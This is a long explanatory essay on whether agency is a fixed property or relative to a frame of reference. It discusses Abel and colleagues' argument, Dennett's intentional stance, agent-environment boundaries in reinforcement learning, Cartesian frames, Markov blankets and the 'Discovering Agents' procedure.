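# Is agency a fixed property of a system or relative to a frame of reference?

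## What does it mean to say that agency depends on a frame of reference?

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Biologists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers mostly agree on easy cases, such as that a person looking for her keys has agency and a pebble doesn't, but they agree much less on why. On one view, whether a system is an agent is a fact about the system itself. On a rival view, the question has no answer until someone has chosen where the system ends, which variables describe it, what counts as a goal and what counts as adaptation. David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues argued for the rival view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), drawing on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how systems learn from numerical feedback which actions to take.

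They begin by asking what principle could settle whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent, a puzzle they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Nearly everyone says the rock isn't one. The thermostat is harder to classify. It keeps a room near a set temperature, which looks like steering an outcome toward a goal, but it does so with just a temperature sensor and a switch. Someone who excludes the thermostat because a designer fixed its goal will have trouble including the robot, whose goal was also fixed by a designer. Someone who includes both because they respond to their surroundings has to explain why the rock, which warms in the sun and rolls when pushed, doesn't also count as responding.

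### The thermostat as an input-output system

Reinforcement learning has a few terms for such cases, and a thermostat illustrates them all. An input-output system is anything that someone describes as receiving inputs and returning outputs over time. The thermostat's input is a temperature reading, say once a minute, and its output is "on" or "off". Its policy is the rule for how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs. If the dial is set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit, a typical policy outputs "on" when the reading is below 64 and "off" when it is above 66. In between, it repeats the last output so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off. To do this, the policy has to take in the past as well as the present reading. If *h* is the record of inputs and outputs so far, a policy π gives a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each possible next output *a*. For the thermostat, the probabilities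 are all 0 or 1.

The environment is everything the thermostat exchanges inputs and outputs with, including the boiler, the room and the weather outside. It takes the thermostat's "on" or "off" as its input and returns the next temperature, which is the thermostat's next input. So the environment is an input-output system too, and a description of only the inputs and outputs doesn't show which of the two is the agent.

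What usually breaks the tie is reward. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) quotes a standard description, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) being a study of how AI systems come to act with less human direction: the environment gives rise to rewards, which are numbers that the agent seeks to maximise over time through its choice of actions. A utility function does the same work more generally, as a numerical score over outcomes that represents a goal. For the thermostat one could write

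U = −( |x₁ − 65| + |x₂ − 65| + |x₃ − 65| + … ),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the temperatures minute by minute. The score is highest when the room never leaves 65 degrees. The thermostat does well by it, and one can therefore describe the thermostat as pursuing a 65-degree room. Yet no part of the device computes U. The person describing the device wrote it down, and could have written down something else.

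In reinforcement learning, the designer normally decides what counts as the agent, the environment and the reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that this habit has left a gap in the field. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which information called the state is enough to predict the next state and the next reward. They have no comparable model of an agent, only particular learning algorithms. The paper also warns against treating reward as a neutral language for goals, because a reward function assumes, among other things, that any two outcomes can be ranked. If agency depends on a frame of reference, studying agents more closely can't supply the missing model by itself, because the model would have to include the choices someone made before the study began.

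### The intentional stance

Dennett instead approached the thermostat by asking how people predict things. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, which one can predict from gravity and friction alone. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the time it is set for, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

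The third strategy, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. Someone using it works out which beliefs the thing ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used the example of a chess-playing computer. The best programs of the day were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the code, so an opponent did better to expect the most rational move.

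The same steps apply to a thermostat. As Bennett describes it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the thermostat perceives that the room is colder than 65 degrees, wants it to be 65, and believes that it can warm the room by closing the switch, so it closes the switch.

Successful prediction alone can't be enough to make something an agent, as Dennett (1981) recognised in *True Believers*, because a lectern, like the rock, would then qualify. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett argued that the stance adds nothing in this case, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and he had chosen the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that nobody can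 in practice get any other way.

The thermostat is an awkward case, because a householder who knows nothing about wiring finds it handy to think of the device as wanting the room warmer, while an engineer has no need to. Bennett proposed a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. When we say it is looking for food, we identify what all those episodes have in common, which we would probably never learn from a physiological account. A thermostat with one kind of input and one switch has very little variety to unify, so it looks like a poor candidate on Bennett's test.

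Dennett preferred to treat the matter as one of degree. A bare thermostat, he pointed out, has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism with other attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. One could add an eye that spots shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography (such as that Winnipeg is cold in December), and the ability to choose fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same machinery could do and the number of interpretations that fit its inner states. Eventually the thermostat becomes a robot, though Dennett saw no single moment at which this happens.

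### Four conditions, and the four choices that match them

The intentional stance is a way of predicting a whole system. It doesn't take agency apart. For the parts, Abel and colleagues went to theoretical biology, and in particular to two papers about the simplest things that could deserve the name of agent. One is by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, from 2009. The other, from 2018, is by Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, who looks for the simplest organisation and the simplest materials from which agency could arise, in nature or in a laboratory. From these Abel and colleagues take four conditions. An agent

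- has a boundary that separates it from its environment;
- is the source of its own action;
- has a goal;
- pursues that goal adaptively.

Barandiaran and colleagues list three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. These correspond to the boundary, the source of action and the goal, and their fuller definition also includes adaptation. They apply the three conditions to five cases. Gas in a container isn't an individual, because its only boundary is the walls someone put around it. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warming serves its needs, but the mother is doing it. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't her actions because they serve no goal of hers. A cell that takes in water by osmosis has a boundary and may benefit from the water, but it doesn't bring the osmosis about. Only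 the fifth case, a bacterium swimming toward food, meets all three conditions.

They found the second condition the hardest to define. The source of an action need not supply the energy for it. A gliding bird supplies almost none and lets the wind carry it, but gliding toward a target is surely something the bird does. Statistical measures of influence don't identify the source either, because a person who has dived off a cliff and a person who has fallen off it are doing nearly the same thing in mid-air. They settled on modulation: an agent is a system that repeatedly changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact. The diver changed those conditions when she jumped.

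Adaptation can mean two different things. In the biological sense used by Barandiaran and colleagues, a change is adaptive only if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. In the broader sense that suits reinforcement learning, a system is adaptive to the extent that its behaviour changes in response to what happens to it, whether or not the change helps to keep the system in existence. A program that gets better at backgammon is adaptive only in the broader sense.

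A reference frame, or frame, is the set of choices that someone makes before judging agency, one for each condition: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a test for goals and a test for adaptation. Causal variables are the quantities in a causal model, which describes how those quantities directly depend on each other and what happens when someone sets one of them from outside. Agency is frame-dependent if changing the frame, without changing the system, can change the verdict (or the amount of agency, for those who measure it).

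| Condition | Matching choice in the frame | A choice on which the thermostat passes | A choice on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system ends | Any stable line will do, such as the casing | Only a line that the system itself produces and maintains |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to use | Temperature reading, switch, boiler | The same, plus the hand that sets the dial |
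| Goal | What counts as having one | Behaviour that scores well on some utility function | A goal that arises from the system's own needs |
| Adaptation | What counts as adapting | Outputs that change with inputs | A rule that itself changes with experience |

Someone who makes all the choices in the third column will call the thermostat an agent, and someone who makes even one of the choices in the last column will not. Both could still be right about how the thermostat works, and agree on every detail of it.

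### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* is short.

1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own action, has a goal and pursues the goal adaptively.
2. Whether a system has a boundary, and where, depends on a choice about how to divide the system from its environment.
3. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on a choice of causal variables.
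4. Whether a system has a goal depends on a choice of what separates real goals from trivial ones, such as the lectern's wish to stay put.
5. Whether a system is adaptive depends on a choice of what counts as a change in its behaviour.
6. Therefore any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame, which is the set of those choices.

The argument depends mainly on steps 2 to 5, which Abel and colleagues assert with different strength, in wording that ranges from "nearly all" through "for many" to "there exist cases". One convincing example is enough to show that "there exist cases" in which the verdict changes, while a claim about "nearly all" systems needs a general reason and still allows exceptions. The conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency, so the weaker premises may not be enough to support it. Abel and colleagues call the argument philosophical and leave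 a formal definition and a proof to later work.

Step 1 draws on Barandiaran and colleagues, who would probably not accept step 6. They require a system to have a boundary and a goal, and also to define its own individuality and generate its own norms without an observer's help. In their account, a system that only satisfies a goal imposed from outside is not a model of agency, which would exclude the thermostat and much of reinforcement learning. Abel and colleagues can borrow these conditions without contradiction while rejecting Barandiaran and colleagues' view of how systems meet them. But their versions of the four conditions are looser than the originals, which may have introduced some of the room for choice.

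### Three positions that are easy to confuse

People who dislike the idea that agency is in the eye of the beholder often reject the claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, because the two can sound alike. There are at least three positions here, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what each implies when a householder calls a thermostat an agent and an engineer says it is not.

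If agency is invariant, meaning the same in every admissible frame, then when two frames disagree about whether a system is an agent, one of them is wrong. Barandiaran and colleagues take this view. They observe that a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell, by contrast, produces and repairs its own membrane, so the boundary between it and its surroundings is there whether or not anyone draws it. They also argue that if an agent needs an observer to mark it off from its environment, and the observer is an agent, then that observer needs another observer, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, some agent must mark itself off from its environment.

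Their definition makes agency relative to a particular coupling between a system and its environment. The woman with Parkinson's disease is an agent when she walks across the room and not when her hand shakes. This relativity is harmless, because both statements hold for every observer and neither depends on anyone's choice.

They also write that an ideal definition of agency would work almost automatically on a mathematical model whose variables carry no labels, letting one find the system, its environment and its norms without further interpretation. They admit that their own definition doesn't get that far, because the modeller often has to choose whether a quantity in their equations is a condition that the agent modulates or just another variable coupled to the rest. They see this as work still to be done. Here they disagree with Abel and colleagues, whose view that agency is frame-dependent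 implies that no amount of further work would remove every such choice.

A second possibility is that agency is relative to a frame but objective once we choose one. The householder and the engineer can then both be right if they use different frames, but if they use the same frame, one of them is wrong. Speed works the same way. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and both descriptions are objectively true.

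Dennett's mature view is close to this one, although his subject was belief rather than agency. "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", he wrote in 1981, but how well the stance works is a matter of objective fact. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without thinking of him as wanting anything. They would still miss that indefinitely many other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern is real, but one can see it only from the intentional stance. Dennett held that even when two interpretations of a person are equally good and better than any other, this is an objective fact about the person.

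The last position is that agency is only a way an observer looks at a system. On this view, neither the householder nor the engineer can be wrong, because each reports a way of looking at the thermostat and there is no further fact for the report to match. Dennett's early paper comes nearest to this position. It calls something an intentional system if one can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. It adds that nothing is an intentional system in itself, only relative to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that the choice of strategy is practical, neither right nor wrong in itself. The paper doesn't fit the position perfectly, because the chess player who adopts the stance can see it fail. Ten years later, Dennett conceded that his wording had invited this reading, and he rejected it. He thought it would be intolerable if a creature were a believer for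 one observer but not for a cleverer one.

Saying that agency depends on a frame of reference is different from saying that it comes in degrees. Dennett's series from thermostat to robot to human being has no sharp break, but a quantity can come in degrees and still have the same value for everyone, as the number of grains in a heap does. Frame dependence is also different from uncertainty. Two biologists may argue for years over whether a microbe is pursuing a goal, and one of them may simply be right.

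Abel and colleagues' conclusion fits most naturally with the view that agency is relative and objective, since a measurement made relative to a frame can still be correct or incorrect. That fit depends on which frames are allowed. If any frame is allowed, including one with a test for goals that the lectern passes, then the rock is also an agent in some frame, and the householder and the engineer can each keep their verdict by adjusting a definition. Physicists have a rule for which frames of reference they may use and how to convert a speed from one to another, but nobody has yet agreed on a similar rule for agency.

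## Does someone have to choose where an agent ends and its environment begins?

Before anyone can judge whether a system is an agent, they have to say which system they mean. This is usually easy with a bacterium or a person, but tools make it harder. A woman feeling her way across a dark room with a stick learns where the furniture is through the stick's tip, and while she does this the stick works much like a long finger. When she turns on the light and looks at the stick, it is one more object in the room. Abel and colleagues take the example of a person with a stick from the physicist Niels Bohr, via a memoir O. Klein published in 1967. Bohr's point was that the stick could count as part of what the person acts and observes with, depending on the activity.

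Anna Harutyunyan, one of Abel's co-authors, had already noted in a 2020 essay, *What is an agent?*, that one could plausibly draw the boundary around the person and the stick or around the person alone. The boundary may also move over time. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that what counts as an action or an observation can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment, much as a practised user of the stick stops noticing it.

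The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their main example, which Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) retell in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Inga and Otto are both going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook is always available to Otto, it does for him what memory does for Inga, so we should treat the two alike and count the notebook as part of his mind.

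Their critics Adams and Aizawa answered that being coupled to a thing doesn't make it part of you. Otto's notebook may be outside his mind even if he depends on it completely. Adams also objected that a notebook contains only dead symbols. Later defenders of the extended mind used different tests for whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Some asked whether brain and notebook work well together, even if the notebook does nothing that a memory would do. Others asked whether Otto makes sense of the world partly through it.

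Abel and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers for the claim that there are often many meaningful ways to draw a boundary. But Clark and Chalmers thought Otto's notebook was part of his mind, Adams and Aizawa thought it wasn't, and neither side thought the answer was up to whoever was describing Otto. People can disagree for decades about where a boundary lies simply because it is hard to find. To show that someone has to choose the boundary, we need a case in which two boundaries are equally good and something important depends on which one we use.

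### One learner, two boundaries

Reinforcement learning has cases like this. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts from programs that learn to play Atari games. The game produces a high-resolution screen, a pre-processing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small picture to estimate how good each move would be. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, in which case the agent receives a small picture. One can just as well count it as part of the agent, which then receives the full screen and shrinks it. The computer runs the same code either way. (Anyone who asks whether a language model agent ends at the model or includes the software around it faces a similar choice.)

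The choice affects one of the central quantities in the field, the optimal value function Q\*. For a state *s* and an action *a*, Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the best possible player can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q\*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *r* + γ · max Q\*(*s*′, *a*′) ],

where E stands for the average over chance events, *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions *a*′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future.

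Suppose an enemy's bullet is one pixel wide and disappears when the picture shrinks. If the state is the full screen, Q\* has one value for the screen with the bullet and another for the screen without it. If the state is the small picture (strictly, the whole history of small pictures and moves), the two screens are the same state, and Q\* has a single value that averages over both. A researcher who wants a program to learn Q\* therefore has to specify which definition of the state they are using.

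Jiang's smallest example illustrates this with numbers. It is like a slot machine with one lever and a lamp. Half the time the lamp is red and the lever pays 1, and the rest of the time the lamp is green and the lever pays 0. The learner watches through a black-and-white camera, so it can't tell red from green. It has to pick the best predictor of the payout from a list of candidate functions, but the list has only one, which predicts 0.5 whatever the colour.

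A guarantee of the usual theoretical kind sets a floor under what the learner will earn:

expected reward ≥ *v*\* − 2√( *C*(ε + ε′) ).

Here *v*\* is the highest expected reward anyone could get, which is 0.5 because pulling the lever is the only available action. *C* reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 when there is only one. ε is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0. ε′ is the mean squared gap between the best candidate on the list and the true reward function.

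If the camera belongs to the environment, the learner faces a single context with an expected payout of 0.5. The candidate is exactly right, so ε′ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If the camera belongs to the learner, there are two contexts, with payouts of 1 and 0. The candidate misses each by 0.5, so ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That guarantee is worthless, because the machine never pays less than 0. The learner pulls the same lever and earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

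Jiang lists which quantities depend on the boundary in this way and which don't.

| Quantity | What it is | Does it change with the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Value functions | Expected future reward from each state | Yes |
| Optimal policy, and the reward it earns | The best way to act, given what the agent can observe | Yes |
| Bellman error | How far a candidate function is from satisfying the Bellman equation | Yes |
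| Behaviour of many learning algorithms | What the program does, once someone has fixed its candidate functions | No |
| Expected return of a fixed policy | Average total reward from following one given rule | No |

The last row holds because one can run the policy many times and average the total reward without having to say where the environment begins.

The optimal policy can change greatly depending on where the boundary is drawn. Computer games get their chance events from a pseudorandom generator, code whose current state determines every number it will produce. If we count that state as something the agent can observe, nothing in the game is random any more, and the best possible player plays cards as if the whole deck were face up. Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0" and shows that such a player can be useless as a teacher. In Jiang's example, a game ends with a choice between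 two actions, and only the teacher can observe what determines which one is rewarded. The teacher always gets the final reward, so it has no reason to play the earlier moves well. But the learner's chances depend on those earlier moves, and copying the teacher won't improve them.

For some algorithms, the choice of boundary can affect what the program does. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by playing the game forward many times from the current position, so the programmer has to decide what restarting from the same position means. The programmer can copy the computer's memory, including the random generator, or reproduce the sequence of observations and actions so far. Only copying the memory also copies the random outcomes still to come, so the program may choose different moves depending on the method.

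Jiang's main result is an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever one puts the boundary. Roughly, it replaces conditions on individual states with conditions on averages, taken only over data that the learner's candidate policies could generate. In the slot-machine example, a prediction of 0.5 is correct on average, so the new guarantee is 0.5 whichever side of the boundary the camera is on. Jiang doesn't want to abandon the older style of analysis, which is mathematically easier, but the result shows that a quantity that depends on the boundary in one theory can have a boundary-independent counterpart in a better one.

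### A different boundary or a different system?

Abel and colleagues rely heavily on Jiang when they claim that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, and that key quantities of an agent can change with the boundary. They cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the second claim, apparently by mistake, since the preprint lists these quantities in Section 6.1. That list does support the claim. Proposition 10 instead shows that no algorithm can reliably tell from a limited sample whether the true value function is among its candidates. For example, if a lamp has so many colours that none has yet come up twice, a machine whose payouts depend on the colour looks just like one that pays out at random.

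"Nearly all" is harder to justify. One can redescribe any reinforcement learning problem with a boundary like boundary 0, so more than one boundary is always available in that field. But Jiang also notes that no realistic agent could observe all the future luck, so boundary 0 is a poor example of a plausible boundary. For most systems, the case for several plausible boundaries rests on examples like the screen and the stick, which are good but don't amount to a general argument.

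The optimal policy and the value functions on the list describe how well an ideal player could do. They are standards for judging a learner, so they can change while the learner stays the same. None of Jiang's boundaries makes the Atari program stop being an agent, and the paper doesn't discuss whether it is one.

A more basic difficulty is that frame dependence requires the system to stay the same while the frame changes, but moving the boundary seems to pick out a different system. If one person says a loaded car weighs 1,500 kilograms and another says 1,400, because only the first counts the luggage, they are weighing different things, and their answers don't show that weight is relative to an observer. In the same way, "the woman is an agent" and "the woman with her stick is an agent" could both be plain facts about two overlapping systems.

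Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They grant that it is natural to say we get a different agent when we draw the boundary differently, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone, since they take the other three conditions to be frame-dependent too. That is fair, but it means the boundary supports their conclusion less than it seemed to. Someone does have to say which system they are asking about, as they would for weight. The boundary would make agency relative in a more interesting way only if there were no fact about which systems are worth asking about. The lack of such a fact hardly matters for the weight of a car and its luggage, but it might matter for agency, because if any collection of things will do, then half a thermostat and the moon together are also a candidate.

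In more recent work, Harutyunyan and colleagues question whether there is a clean line between agent and environment. They trace the sharp division to the assumption that the present state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. Where that assumption fails, they argue, an agent benefits from arranging its surroundings as well as acting on them, as people do when they tidy a desk before working. Even expert Tetris players rotate falling pieces on the screen more than they need to, though they could do it in their heads. The researchers treat a good fit between agent and surroundings as something an agent seeks in addition to reward. Their case is mostly conceptual, with only a sketch of the mathematics, and anyone studying this fit still needs a rough idea of what counts as the agent and what counts as its surroundings.

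### Cartesian frames

Other researchers have kept the boundary between agent and environment but used mathematics that allows it to be drawn in different places. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, although real agents are part of the world they act on. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) proposes a formalism in which the same world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways.

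A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that takes one member of each and returns the resulting world. It covers only the boundary between agent and environment, so it is narrower than the reference frames of Abel and colleagues. When A and E are small, one can write the frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. On a cold day, with a heater that may be broken, the frame for a thermostat's switch looks like this:

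| | Heater works | Heater is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch on** | warm room | cold room |
| **Switch off** | cold room | cold room |

Garrabrant says an agent can ensure an outcome if at least one row contains only that outcome, and can prevent it if at least one row doesn't contain it. An agent that can do both controls the outcome. The switch doesn't control whether the room is warm. It can prevent warmth by being off, but it can't ensure warmth, because the "on" row includes a cold room.

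If the heater counts as part of the agent instead, the larger agent has four possible states (on and working, on and broken, off and working, off and broken), and nothing in its environment varies. The row for "on and working" contains only a warm room, and the other rows contain only a cold one. The larger agent can therefore ensure warmth, and it controls whether the room is warm, although nothing in the house has changed.

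*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls this step internalizing and the reverse step externalizing. It also defines how the smaller agent relates to the larger one. The switch is a subagent of the switch and heater together, as a player is a subagent of a team.

We can also make warmth ensurable without moving the boundary if we assume that the heater works and delete the right-hand column. Garrabrant and colleagues treat that as a separate operation. The distinction helps clarify ordinary talk about thermostats, because someone who says that the thermostat controls the temperature may be counting the heater as part of the thermostat, or may just be assuming that the heater works.

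Moving the boundary also changes what an agent can observe. For Garrabrant, an agent can observe a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact, as when a person carries an umbrella only if it rains. He proves that, outside degenerate cases, an agent can't observe anything it controls. If the whole world is inside the agent, the agent controls everything and observes nothing. At the other extreme, a bystander with only one option controls nothing and counts as observing everything, but only because it has no choice to adjust.

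These operations provide part of what the comparison with physics lacked, a way to convert a description in one frame into one in another. Whether one agent is a subagent of another is also a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on who is asking. Garrabrant hoped the formalism would help separate the features of agency that stay the same when the description changes from those that depend heavily on how one divides up the world.

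The formalism has no rule for which frames to allow. Swapping the rows and columns of the thermostat table leaves the pattern of warm and cold rooms unchanged, so a heater that "chooses" between working and being broken has as much power over the room as the switch has. Nobody thinks heaters choose to break, but the formalism assumes free choice among the rows and leaves out both goals and what the agent actually does. It shows what the switch, the heater or the pair could bring about if it were an agent, but leaves open whether any of them is one.

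### Can statistics find the boundary?

If there were a measurable difference between good boundaries and bad ones, nobody would need to choose. The best-known candidate is the Markov blanket, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. Divide a set of variables into internal ones (μ), external ones (η) and the ones in between (*b*). The variables in between form a Markov blanket if

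p(μ, η | *b*) = p(μ | *b*) · p(η | *b*).

Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives them no further information about the inside, and vice versa. *Answering Schrödinger's question* divides the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states can't influence, and active states, which the external states can't influence. In a thermostat, the temperature reading would be a sensory state and the signal to the boiler an active one.

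The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed the free energy principle, which gives Markov blankets a much larger role. According to the principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were inferring the properties of its environment, and its blanket makes it distinct. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a blanket and that blankets can combine into larger ones, with nested boundaries from single cells up to human beings. *Multiscale integration* makes the strongest claim for blankets, describing the formalism as "a principled account of what constitutes a system, and what does not", and gives the example of a cell, whose blanket is its membrane.

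Finding the boundary is harder than the example of the cell suggests. Suppose five variables form a chain in which each directly affects only the next: the weather, the room temperature, the sensor reading, the switch and the boiler. The switch's blanket is the reading and the boiler. But the room temperature also has a blanket, the weather and the reading, and the reading and switch together have another. The calculation gives the correct blanket for any chosen set of variables, but it doesn't determine which set to choose. The blanket also depends on which variables are listed. If someone adds the voltage in the wire between the sensor and the switch, the switch's blanket becomes the voltage and the boiler.

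In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue that the literature conflates two ideas. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model, useful for reasoning about the model's variables. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They argue that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can justify only limited philosophical conclusions, whereas Friston blankets could justify more ambitious ones but need strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, adds in his own summary that conclusions about what really exists need further metaphysical premises. The thermostat chain fits this diagnosis. Its blankets are real features of the chain, but treating one as an agent's boundary also requires assuming that these are the right variables and that the switch is the right starting point.

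*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) showed that published definitions of the Markov blanket aren't equivalent, and gave counterexamples to the original form of a central result. The reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accepts some of these points but denies that any of them undermines the principle. Even if the reply is right, anyone who wants to use Markov blankets to find agents still has to choose a definition.

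*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* drew several dozen published commentaries, which reached no consensus. *There is no “inference within a model”* goes further than the original paper, arguing that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind stops at the skull, the question raised by Otto's notebook. Defenders of blankets have a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. A general theory of agents doesn't have to give a single boundary, because a person and the cells that make up that person can all have real boundaries. A theory also isn't arbitrary just because it needs extra assumptions, since applying mathematics to the world always requires some.

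That answer protects the reality of the boundaries, but it gives up on using the statistics to choose among them. It also doesn't distinguish agents from other things. Even if every living system has a blanket, it doesn't follow that everything with a blanket is alive, let alone an agent. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* later restates the free energy principle so that it applies to any "thing" that physically exists, and on that reading a rock has a blanket too.

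More recent work still looks for a basis for agency that doesn't depend on the observer. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, insist on distinguishing a system's own organization from an observer's interpretation of it, and look for that basis in the system's internal dynamics. The usual candidate for an observer-independent boundary is the living cell's membrane, as in Barandiaran and colleagues' account.

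## Does the verdict change with the variables used to describe the system?

A boundary, even one as natural as a cell's membrane, doesn't settle whether an action begins inside or outside it. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the fall and the energy behind it come from the ball and its operator, even though one could describe falling as something the wall does. Abel and colleagues use this example to explain why an agent has to be the source of its own action. A bird that flaps its wings, by contrast, seems to start the movement itself.

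Energy doesn't reliably distinguish the bird from the wall, as the case of the gliding bird showed. Tracing the causes further back doesn't help either, because the wrecking ball's operator was also caused to act, for example by his employer's instruction. A more promising difference is that the bird flaps because of what flapping does. If flapping pushed it downward, it would soon stop flapping, but the wall would have fallen the same way regardless of the consequences.

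Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe doesn't fit, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

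The definition covers more than the source of action, because a system that adapts to the consequences of its actions must also have something like a goal. Abel and colleagues claim only that the definition roughly captures the condition they have in mind. It is still their main evidence that the source of action depends on a frame, and it has the advantage of coming with an experiment.

### A mouse on ice

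In Kenton and colleagues' smallest example of the experiment, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one.

Three object-level variables describe what happens on a single trial: the mouse's choice *D*, its final position *X*, and its utility *U*, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each has a mechanism variable that fixes how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism for *X* is the probability *p* = 0.75 that the mouse lands where it meant to, the mechanism for *U* is the probability *q* = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for *D* is the mouse's rule for choosing.

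Picking the mouse up once and putting it in the left-hand square is an intervention on an object-level variable, while moving the cheese for all future trials is an intervention on a mechanism. The mouse has to be able to find out about the change to the mechanism, so the experimenter keeps the new conditions in place for many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by landing on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is

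*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left succeeds with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, and left becomes the better choice. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side has the same effect. A mouse that learns about either change will reverse its rule.

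The procedure for finding agents checks for reversals like this, and using it doesn't require knowing in advance that the mouse is an agent or likes cheese.

1. The experimenter holds all the variables fixed except two, changes one of those two, and sees whether the other responds. If it does, an arrow goes from the first to the second. After every pair has had its turn, the diagram has the ordinary arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese. It also has two arrows between mechanisms, because the mouse's rule responds both to the slipperiness of the ice and to the location of the cheese.
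2. The experimenter then tests what the mouse values for its own sake. Suppose the mouse now gets the cheese or misses it regardless of where it lands. It stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The cheese has nothing further downstream in the model, so there is no such link to cut, and the mouse's response to the cheese's location passes this test.
3. Next comes a check that the mouse responds for the sake of an outcome. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to follow the cheese around, and it stops doing so.
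4. An arrow between mechanisms that passes both tests is called terminal. The algorithm labels the variable at its start a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Here the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism for *U* to the mechanism for *D*, so the mouse's choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions. One is that any agents present always choose the option with the highest expected utility, however the experimenter changes the conditions. Real mice do not always do this. The proof shows that the procedure can identify idealised agents where they exist, but not that everything that passes its tests deserves to be called an agent. The procedure can also go wrong when an assumption fails. For example, if a robot assists a human and both have the same utility function, the procedure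 labels them as a single agent.

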